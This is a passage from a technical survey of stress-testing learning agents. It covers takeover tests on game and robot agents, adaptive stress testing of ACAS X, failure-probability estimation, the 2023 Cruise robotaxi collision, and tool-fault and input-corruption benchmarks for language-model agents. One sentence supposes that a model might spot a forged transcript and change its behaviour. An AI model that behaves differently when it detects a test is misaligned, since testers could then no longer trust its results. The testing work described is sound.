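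Eniser, Lin and colleagues appear to have counted bugs in the same pool of states they drew on for extra training. An agent could improve on those states without improving on similar ones, as the regressions after Kang and colleagues' repairs suggest. Counting bugs in a fresh pool would show whether the agent also improves on states outside the original pool.

### Agents that take over from others

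Before these testing tools existed, researchers had agents take over games in progress to find out how well the agents generalise. Witty and colleagues did this in 2018 with an agent playing Amidar. For the takeovers from human players, they used games from four people, who played 30 each. The agent performed worse in off-policy states and worse still in unreachable ones, where its games were shorter and its estimates of future reward were less accurate. It overestimated the value of both kinds of state, whereas its errors from ordinary starts were small and went in both directions.

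Witty and colleagues trained agents on the edited boards, and the one trained with enemies missing reached only 14% of the normal score. The low score must come from poor training rather than from the board, because the enemies follow a fixed timetable and a player could score just as well by repeating the moves that work against all five. A validation policy like Kang and colleagues' could fail from a solvable state in the same way.

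The Amidar agents differed only slightly, in network size or training. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran a larger, related test in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, using 160 independently trained agents that controlled four kinds of simulated robot. They recorded 200 runs of each agent, kept the 100 with the highest reward, and took five states from each of those runs. Another agent then took over from those states and failed if the robot fell. The table gives the average failure rates when both agents had trained with the same algorithm (SAC, TD3 or PPO). The last column gives the range of failure rates for the agents that had produced the states.

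| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Original agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% | 0.6–3.9% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% | 0–0.8% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 0.6–1.1% |

The original agents rarely fell from these states, so nearly all the failures were avoidable. Each humanoid agent had learned to hold its upper body in its own posture, and an agent that took over had to change that posture without losing balance. The difference between agents mattered much less for the four-legged robot, which is hard to tip over.

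Lan and colleagues also tested agents trained to withstand false observations. When these agents took over from PPO agents, they did better than ordinary PPO agents in Hopper, failing 36.8% of the time compared with 56.5%, but slightly worse in Walker2d. An agent that passes tests with altered observations may therefore still be unable to cope with an unfamiliar state.

Such failures arise partly because an agent often trains mainly on states that its own policy visits. *Bad Habits* (2023) found that PPO agents, which learn from their current policy's runs, did badly away from their preferred routes in three environments, while agents that learned from a large store of older runs did not. Overriding 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented this poor performance. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, which nearly doubled the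 total reward both after human starts and on all the edited boards. *Explore-Go*, a training method, similarly begins each episode with exploration for a random number of steps, and the agent learns only from what follows.

### Reachable states that never arise

Reaching a state through legal actions shows that the state is possible, but the deployed agent chooses its own actions. If its policy is deterministic and the environment has no randomness, the agent will never leave its usual trajectories, so a failure anywhere else will never occur. A reachable state can also be very unlikely. In Amidar, where the player has five moves to choose from, a tester choosing moves at random has about a one in ten million chance of producing a specific series of ten. The deployed agent has no chance of producing that series unless something interferes with its choices.

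So a tester needs a reason why the agent might end up off its usual route. The braking car never coasts past 40 m by itself, but half a second of spray over the sensor would make it do so. The more common such spray is, the more the failure at 30 m matters. Other states may have no plausible cause. A backtracking search may reach the goal through a long series of last-moment escapes that no sensor fault or gust of wind would reproduce, and the search does not flag this. Sampling the walk from the agent's own action probabilities favours moves that the agent nearly made, but those probabilities don't measure how often it would make them in use.

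How an agent will be used sometimes determines whether it needs to handle states produced by another controller. Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human driver in the middle of a journey. Such a system would routinely start from states produced by the human's driving, and a tester could collect those states from recorded journeys. Nobody is likely to swap a humanoid robot's controller in mid-stride, so the 81.6% failure rate shows how narrowly those agents had learned to walk but gives little indication of how often they would fall in use.

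## Adaptive stress testing: disturbances at every step, weighed by probability

Adaptive stress testing (AST) gives the tester both a cause for an unusual state and the likelihood of that cause. A search program chooses a disturbance at every step of a simulated run, and a probability model specifies how likely each disturbance is. The program looks for the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, presented the method in 2015 and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is related to the ACAS Xu networks that Pang and colleagues tested. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, which large airliners already carried.

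### The search and its reward

Each run begins from a fixed initial state. At each step, the agent acts and the search picks a disturbance. The simulator then calculates the next state from the current state, the action and the disturbance, which keeps the run coherent. In the braking example, the search could choose the half-second lapse in detection as a disturbance.

Write p(x | s) for the probability of disturbance x in state s, or its probability density if x is a continuous quantity such as a turn rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as maximising

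p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁),

on condition that the final state sₜ is a failure. The search learns from a reward R(s, x), which equals

- R_E if s is terminal and a failure, where R_E is a constant of zero or more
- −d if s is terminal and not a failure, where d is the miss distance
- log p(x | s) otherwise.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum. Two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 give rewards of −2.3 and −4.6. These add up to −6.9, which is the logarithm of 0.001, the probability that both occur.

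R_E has to be large enough that an improbable failure scores higher than a safe run. If the half-second lapse happens once in 10,000 approaches, it adds log(1/10,000) = −9.2 to the score. The undisturbed run has almost no probability penalty and stops 4.8 m short, so it scores about −4.8. With R_E = 0, the safe run would score higher than the crash. With R_E = 100, the crash scores 90.8, and the search can improve on that only by finding a more probable way to crash.

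The 2015 version gave a reward of 0 for a failure, −∞ for a run that ended without one, and log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) at every other step. This scored a near miss the same as a miss by a kilometre, so the search had little to guide it. Lee and colleagues replaced −∞ with a large penalty based on the miss distance before running their experiments.

The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program with an internal memory that the testers could neither read nor set. They controlled it through random seeds, which determine the output of a simulator's random number generator. Each step has its own seed, which fixes the disturbance at that step. To return to an earlier moment, the search restarts the run and replays the same seeds, which also restores the program's memory.

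The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, stores the seed sequences it has tried as a tree. In each iteration, it follows branches that have earned high rewards, with a bonus for rarely tried branches, then adds a new step and finishes the run with random seeds. With the settings in these experiments, a point in the tree visited 100 times would have about 25 different continuations.

### Near mid-air collisions

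Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations for two aircraft from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace, selecting those likely to bring the aircraft close together. The disturbances were the pilots' own changes of speed, climb rate and turn rate. Once ACAS X issued an advisory, the pilots followed its vertical instruction exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no noise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet (30 m) of each other vertically and 500 feet (152 m) horizontally.

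With 2,000 iterations per start and up to 50 one-second steps per run, the search found a failure from 18 of the 100 starts. It found failures from 25 of 100 starts in which three aircraft converged on one point. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, the tree search found more failures as computing time increased, while random sampling found none in the same time.

The 18% is the share of starts from which the search found at least one path to failure, however improbable, so it is not a failure rate. In ordinary simulations using the same encounter model, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 1 in 5,700 encounters.

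Most of the failures had several causes. In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X told the first pilot to climb but before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed from below the other aircraft, which brought the two together. Other failures involved fast turns, pilots who moved against the advice before complying, or an aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass.

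The most useful failure for the designers occurred with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages. They then all received the same climb rate and converged without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

A failure on a probable path may still have been unavoidable. In another three-aircraft encounter, one aircraft was caught between two others, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether it had any good way out. Their differential version of the search runs ACAS X and TCAS side by side from the same seeds and rewards runs in which only one of them fails. From 2,700 starts, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. As with Kang and colleagues' validation policy, the other system's success suggests that a failure was avoidable, unless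 the pilots behaved differently in the two runs.

One of the ACAS X failures began from positions that the aircraft might never have reached in normal flight. The search could not penalise this because its objective includes only the disturbances after the start.

### From one path to the total risk

To decide whether to deploy the braking car, an engineer needs the probability of a crash per approach. A state s contributes

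P(reaching s) × P(failing from s).

A car that coasts for a full second passes through 30 m on its way to 20 m. To count each run only once, the table sorts the lapses by the state in which the sensor recovers. The frequencies are invented for the example.

| State | Chance of reaching it per approach | Chance of a crash from it | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 m, 20 m/s, after a half-second lapse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
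| 20 m, 20 m/s, after a one-second lapse | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 40 m, 25 m/s, above the car's top speed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a fleet that makes a million such approaches a day, the half-second lapse would cause about 100 crashes a day and the one-second lapse about one, while the crash at 25 m/s would add none to the total. Harder braking would prevent the crashes caused by the half-second lapse but not those caused by the one-second lapse.

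The chance of reaching a state may depend on both a starting condition and a later event. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) makes this split in its method for finding rare failures, where a failure needs a rare environment and then a rare run within it. If heavy rain affects 1 in 100 approaches and the lapse occurs in 1 in 100 of those, the lapse occurs in 1 in 10,000 approaches overall. A tester who changes only the initial configuration can make it rain in every run, but the lapse will still occur in only about 1 in 100 runs.

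AST searches for the single most probable failure path, which may account for only a small part of the risk. If the half-second lapse causes a crash once in 10,000 approaches, and 40 other series of disturbances each cause a crash once in 50,000, the total risk is 9 in 10,000. Fixing only the lapse would remove a ninth of it. Lee and colleagues left estimation of the total probability to future work.

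In principle, a tester could calculate the total probability of failure by working backwards. The chance of failing from a state is the average of the chances from the states that could follow, weighted by how likely each is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives this recursion for text that a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, so testers have to estimate the total from samples.

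### Estimating the probability of failure

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate, called Monte Carlo, is to draw disturbances at their normal frequencies and count the failures. It needs many runs if failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of the Go2 robot, which fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. A tester would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

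Importance sampling makes failures more common in the tests and then corrects for it. The tester draws each series of disturbances xᵢ from a proposal distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and estimates

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × 1[run i fails],

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For the braking car, the tester could cause the half-second lapse in half of the runs. Each crash then has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 0.0002. If 500 of 1,000 runs crash, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would have a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all in 1,000 runs.

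The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Corso and colleagues point out that constructing it requires the probability of failure, which is what the tester wants to estimate. In practice, the proposal may neglect some kinds of failure, a problem Yang and colleagues call under-coverage.

A second kind of crash might happen once in 20,000 approaches but only once in a million draws from the proposal distribution. In 1,000 runs the tester would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be a third too low. If it did appear, its weight of 50 would make the estimate more than 300 times too high. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning sign, but that can't reveal a failure that no run has produced. Drawing 10% of the runs from the real distribution keeps every weight below 10, but it doesn't make the second kind of crash much easier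 to find.

Long runs make the problem worse because a run's weight is the product of its per-step ratios. A ratio of 1.25 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 70,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore lets the proposal depend on the current state. For the braking car, such a proposal could leave the sensor undisturbed at 80 m and concentrate the lapses around 40 m. The method gave more accurate estimates than Monte Carlo and earlier importance sampling on four simulated systems.

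Subset simulation instead divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If the car comes within 3 m of the obstacle in 10% of approaches, within 1 m in 5% of those, and hits it in 2% of those, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of self-driving tests in industry, practitioners said they already use similar techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables.

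Another recent approach, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), trains a diffusion model to produce failures. It starts with random series of disturbances, keeps those that bring the vehicles closest together, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with the model's own output. It aims to sample from the whole distribution of failures instead of finding the most likely one.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compared AST and DiFS on the motion-planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the search added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Monte Carlo found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15%. After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6%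 of 300 runs, and DiFS in 3% of 300.

The collisions AST found nearly all followed a similar pattern. They were much less probable under the noise model than those DiFS found, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491, although AST is the method designed to find the most likely failure. Warner and colleagues report how often each search produced a collision but do not convert these rates into a probability of failure in use.

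Four of the nine DiFS collisions were classified as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake at more than 7 m/s². But the required braking exceeded that threshold only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so the truck might have avoided the collisions by braking earlier. The same test would classify the braking car's crash from 30 m as unavoidable, because 10 m from the obstacle the car needs to brake at 10 m/s² and can manage only 8. To judge whether the policy was at fault, a tester should check whether a safe plan exists starting from the moment the disturbance ends.

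Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models, where the randomness comes from token sampling. They alter the model's weights to make the rare output more common, sample from the altered model, and correct the estimate using the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of output, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For GPT-2 outputs rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16. That is a large error for most purposes, but ordinary sampling would take more than ten million runs, on average, to produce such an output once.

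### How far the disturbance model can be trusted

The main objection to all these methods is that their results depend on p. If the half-second lapse happens once in 1,000 approaches instead of once in 10,000, the risk is ten times as high. For language models with a fixed input, the tester can calculate p exactly, because it is the model's own distribution. For spray, pilots and other drivers, someone has to model p.

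The aircraft experiments assumed perfect sensors and fully compliant pilots, which rules out some real failures. The pilot model also ignored the warnings of nearby traffic that ACAS X gives before it issues an advisory, so it probably made sudden dives towards another aircraft too common. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* argues more generally that tests of collision-avoidance systems have paid limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots.

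Correlation between disturbances over time can matter more than how common they are. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across time. If the car's sensor takes ten readings a second and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the obstacle, the probability of five independent misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁵. But a single burst of spray can block all five readings. If such bursts occur once in 10,000 approaches, the independent model underestimates the probability of five misses by a factor of a hundred billion. A better model would include the spray in the state, so that one missed reading makes the next more likely.

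One option is to fit the model to data, as was done with radar records for the aircraft encounter model. This works best for common events, since even a large set of records contains few examples of the rare events that cause most failures.

Warner and colleagues instead treat their noise model as an upper limit. The standard deviation of its position error along the road is 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, or 2 m at 50 m. They argue that a sensor meeting this specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, the model draws new noise at each step, and a real sensor can have small errors that persist. Warner and colleagues found that the truck collided only when the noise was biased to the left. Independent noise would be to the left for 20 steps in a row only about once in a million times, but a slightly misaligned camera could err to the left for that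 long on every drive.

An uncertain model may still be good enough to compare two systems. The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X varied by a factor of more than 100 across three sets of simulated encounters, from 0.017% to 1.9%, but it was lower than with TCAS on all three, by 17% to 54%.

A tester can also report the two factors of the risk separately. The car is certain to crash from 30 m at 20 m/s, however often spray puts it there. If better data on spray arrive later, the tester can recalculate the weights p/q without repeating the runs, provided those runs cover the disturbances that now matter.

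An event that the model leaves out has a probability of zero, so the search never tries it and recalculation cannot add it to the estimate. For example, a model limited to sensor noise and ordinary driving would not include another car throwing a pedestrian into the agent's path.

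## The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi, with nobody on board, hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later gave California's regulators a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that the documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

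### From the traffic light to the first impact

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both moved off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian then stepped into that crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in about 2.6 seconds and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking first, and its driver later fled.

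The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car first touched her. The first two speeds are approximate because Koopman read them from a graph.

| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---:|---|---:|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph (2.5 m/s) |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph (6.0 m/s) |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (9.7 m/s) | 17.6 mph (7.9 m/s) |
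| −1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph (8.0 m/s) |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph (8.5 m/s) |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s) |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over | Rises to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

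The software had tracked the pedestrian since before the car stopped at the light. Almost five seconds before the impact, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could have led to a collision. But it checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own, not whether the Nissan might hit her. Exponent lists this failure to anticipate the collision as a contributing factor. Koopman also objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane. The software had predicted that she would be out of the lane in time, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

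After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something was in the road ahead, regardless of whether it identified that as a person.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough. She landed in the lane at that moment, when the car was 21.5 feet (6.6 m) from the point of impact. The state was therefore still solvable, but only for an agent that reacted immediately, and the software took another half-second. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, about two seconds earlier. Koopman accepts the first finding, but the two are hard to reconcile because earlier braking would have given the car more room to stop.

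A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake to a stop. Even a driver who noticed the Nissan's collision would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop but would have had only 2.9 seconds.

### The decision to pull over

After a collision, the software decided whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, which side had made contact, and how severe the impact seemed. The software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its trouble recognising the pedestrian didn't affect this decision.

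The software misjudged where the car hit the pedestrian, which it worked out from tracking data just before the impact. She was by then so close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so it chose to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

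The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. From Exponent's account, it seems the car would have stayed where it was if either the software had correctly identified the point of contact or the map had been correct.

The car stood still for only about 0.05 seconds before dragging the pedestrian forward. Her body then held the car back, and one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car without recognising that someone was underneath. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's chief executive said the cars were programmed to continue for up to 100 feet (30 m) in search of a safe place to stop.

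This second movement was easy to avoid, unlike the first impact, because the car only had to stay still. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again by then. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them.

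The California Department of Motor Vehicles also based its safety objection on the second movement, which increased the risk of further injury (*Order of Suspension*, 2023). It suspended Cruise's permit for commercial driverless operation both for this reason and because, it said, Cruise had failed to disclose the movement.

### Which tests could have produced this state?

Both investigations excluded Cruise's wider safety processes, so they don't show which situations its engineers had tested beforehand. The accident can still serve as a test case for choosing perturbation points. The state after the first impact was clearly reachable, and it was off-policy because reaching it required another driver's action. The question is which test designs could have produced both that state and the software's mistaken record of the collision.

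Any such test has to continue after the first collision. In adaptive stress testing, a run normally ends when the agent fails, so the search would never reach the decision to pull over. The ten-second runs that Pang and colleagues used for one driving agent would also be too short. A run that began as the cars moved off would end less than a second after the impact, while the real sequence lasted about 18 seconds. An oracle that checks only whether a collision occurred would return the same result whether the car then stayed still or dragged someone.

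Changing the starting positions would not have reproduced the collision if the other traffic behaved well, as MDPFuzz's set-up in CARLA guarantees, because the Nissan would have stopped for the pedestrian. A tester could instead start a run with a person already under the stationary car, which would reproduce the physical situation 1.78 seconds after the impact. But the software would have no record of a collision, and so no reason to choose a response to one. If the car drove away, the test would show that the software couldn't detect a person underneath, but not that it had misjudged the point of contact.

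A tester could have produced the whole sequence by scripting the pedestrian to stop in the Nissan's lane and the Nissan not to brake. The tester would set both behaviors before the run, as part of the initial configuration, although the collision they cause comes more than six seconds after the cars move off. The software would build its own record of the scene from a coherent run.

Such a test would need a detailed physical simulation, because the software's mistake depended on the position of one leg. Accounts of the real event differ on the pedestrian's position. Exponent says she landed face down on the road, while one of Cruise's remote assistants recalled seeing her "flung onto" the bonnet of the Cruise car. A tester would need to try many speeds for the Nissan and many landing positions for the pedestrian.

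Someone would also have to think of the script and consider it worth running. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used words such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through such an impact. He argues that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also suggests that the software could have anticipated a more ordinary danger, that the pedestrian might notice the Nissan and run back across the Cruise car's lane.

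A tester could avoid simulating the collision with the Nissan by editing the state directly, pausing the run when the Cruise car was 6.6 m away and placing the pedestrian on the road in front of it. Her new position would be reachable, but her jump from the next lane would be inconsistent with what the software had just recorded. The software might treat her as a new object, track her accurately and correctly register a frontal impact. The car would then stay put, and the test would miss the flaw.

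The tester could also wait until the car had stopped, put the pedestrian underneath and write a side impact into the software's memory. This would show what the car does after the mistake, including whether it detects that it is dragging someone, but not whether the software would make the mistake.

If disturbances were applied during the run, a search program could choose the actions of the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian at each step. It might find the sequence without anyone scripting it, and the software's memory would remain consistent with the scene. The disturbance model would have to allow other road users to collide with each other. It would also have to let a driver's inattention persist, since the pedestrian stood in the Nissan's lane for 1.8 seconds before the car hit her. A search for the most probable failure might still return a simpler collision, such as a pedestrian stepping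 out directly in front of the Cruise car.

With either design, the result would also depend on the map. With a correct map, the car might stay still even after misjudging the point of contact, and the test would pass. The map error was present before the journey began and the Nissan's collision happened during it, so to reproduce this failure a tester would have to combine a particular initial configuration with a later event, or with a script that causes one.

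### The software recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report*, dated 2 November 2023, recalled the software on all 950 of the company's driverless systems. According to the report, the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The remedy was an update to the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. The recall did not cover the prediction and braking that preceded the first impact.

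Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not say how it had established this. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only one collision, and the update might still fail if the person landed at a different angle or the sensors detected a different part of the body.

After the accident, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running what it called extensive simulations of similar situations. CalMatters (2023) reported that the company also planned to include the accident in future simulation tests, so that its cars could better decide whether to pull over. A fuzzer could use the accident as a seed and vary the pedestrian's position, the Nissan's speed and the map.

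### How often such a state might occur

Cruise estimated from its review that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would have one to ten such collisions a year. The recall report does not include the calculation behind this range.

The accident gives an even less precise estimate. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. One event in five million miles is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. The calculation also assumes that the five million miles were a sample chosen in advance, but it is being made because the accident happened, which tends to make such events look more common than they are.

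The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to avoiding pedestrians or to the cars' behaviour after a collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), 1,113 of them involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five involved a collision with one, and three of those collisions caused an injury. These figures aren't enough to calculate the missing rate, because they include neither the miles driven nor the number of collisions that left someone under the car. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so its fleet will provide no more data.

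## Language-model agents: faults in the task and faults during the work

Like the Cruise software, an agent built on a language model acts on its own record of what has happened, but it keeps that record as text, in a transcript. The model writes out its reasoning and calls tools, such as a flight search or a file editor, and the program that runs it adds each message and tool result to the transcript. The model reads the transcript again before every step. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines the policy of such an agent as a rule that turns the history

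hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

into probabilities for the next action, where o, a and r are the observation, action and reward at each step.

Because the agent remembers earlier steps, changing the environment late in a run isn't equivalent to starting a new run in the changed environment. But the tester can read and write that memory. If the tester saves the files, databases and transcript at step 60 and later restores all three, the model receives the same input as before and has the same probabilities for its next action, provided the saved transcript contains everything the model had read.

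### Where a fault can enter

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives the example of booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the agent succeeds if it books the one at 300 in Bob's name. A tester could introduce a fault in several places.

| Place | Example of a change | What makes it coherent |
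|---|---|---|
| Task description | The request asks for "the lowest fare" | Nothing has happened yet |
| Environment set-up | The cheaper flight has one seat left | Nothing has happened yet |
| Tool result | The search returns only the flight at 500 | A real service could cut off its reply |
| Stored data | The last cheap seat sells after the search | Another customer could buy it |
| Transcript | A message from the agent says it has reserved the flight at 500 | The database must show the reservation, and the agent must plausibly have written the message |

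The transcript is the hardest of these to edit. Even if the tester adds the reservation to the database, the forged message may not read like something the model would write, or it may contradict the model's earlier reasoning. The model might then detect the forgery and change its behaviour.

### ReliabilityBench: reworded tasks and failing tools

Gupta measures faults in the task and faults during the work on separate scales. The scale for the task description is ε. At ε = 0.1, the benchmark swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request and adds irrelevant details and corrections, such as a user giving one date and then another. The goal stays the same, so the same check of the final database works for every wording.

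The scale λ applies to tool calls. At λ = 0.2, each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. Half of the faults are timeouts or temporary rate limits, where a service refuses a request because it has received too many. The others return truncated data, outdated data or data in a changed format. The probability of at least one fault in a task with n calls is 1 − 0.825ⁿ. Scheduling tasks take about two calls and travel tasks about five, so their probabilities are 32% and 62%. The same λ is therefore a harsher test for tasks with more calls.

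Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model had 160 runs at each level of rewording, half of them with tool faults. Gemini succeeded in 155 runs with the original wording and 141 with rewording at ε = 0.2, a fall of 8.75 percentage points. GPT-4o's successes fell from 152 to 142, or 6.25 points. With only 20 tasks, a few sensitive ones could account for much of the difference.

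How much tool faults harm performance is less clear. In one comparison at λ = 0.2, ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning and tool calls, lost 7.5 points, and Reflexion, which adds a stage of reflection on failures, lost 10. But in a separate experiment with the same λ, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs with mixed faults, so the faults can't have lowered the success rate by more than 3.75 points. This second experiment does not support Gupta's conclusion that agents degrade more steeply under tool faults than under rewording.

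That experiment also tested three kinds of fault separately, with 80 runs each. One run failed with timeouts, two with truncated replies and five with rate limits. Gupta identifies rate limits as the most damaging fault, and reports that some agents abandoned the task instead of retrying. However, if timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as one to five about a fifth of the time.

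Some of the failures may not be the agent's fault. Suppose an outdated reply lists the flight that costs 500 at 250. The agent could still book the flight that is actually cheaper, so the state is solvable, but a sensible agent would probably book the wrong one. A tester would need to check whether the agent had any sign that the data were wrong, or any reason to search again.

Gupta chose the fault rates and the mix of faults, which are presets in the benchmark's code. The types of fault have recognisable causes, such as a delay in a service or a new version of its interface, but the paper doesn't derive their frequencies from service records. If a real service failed once in 1,000 calls, a task with five calls would encounter a fault in about 0.5% of runs instead of 62%. As with disturbances to a car's sensor, the tester needs the real probabilities to estimate from these results how often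 the agent would fail in use.

The benchmark also draws each fault independently, so an immediate retry has an 82.5% chance of avoiding another fault, whereas every immediate retry would fail during a ten-minute outage. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 explicit errors it encountered and Reflexion from 35 of 52, but these figures don't measure how well either agent would handle a persistent fault.

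### AgentPerturb: altered instructions, context and tool descriptions

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information an agent works from, rather than introducing tool faults during its work. They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long jobs across software applications. Ten models attempted each task once in its original form and once in each of 12 altered forms.

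The 12 forms combine four targets with three types of corruption. The targets are the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, and the tool contract, which describes each tool and the inputs it accepts. In each target, the tester can remove something the agent needs, add something irrelevant, or replace something correct with an error. The tester changes only one target in each altered task.

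One language model writes the alterations, and another checks that the goal is unchanged and the task is still solvable. If an alteration removes necessary information, a simulated user may supply it when the agent asks. The second model's judgement is weaker evidence of solvability than a completed solution, such as the reference traces that Tappler and colleagues found for Super Mario Bros.

Xu and colleagues call these interaction perturbations, but all of them are in the material the agent has before its first step. The context is an invented earlier conversation that the agent reads along with its instructions. A false description of a tool has no effect until the agent uses that tool. The experiments therefore cover late effects of initial changes, but not tool failures during the run.

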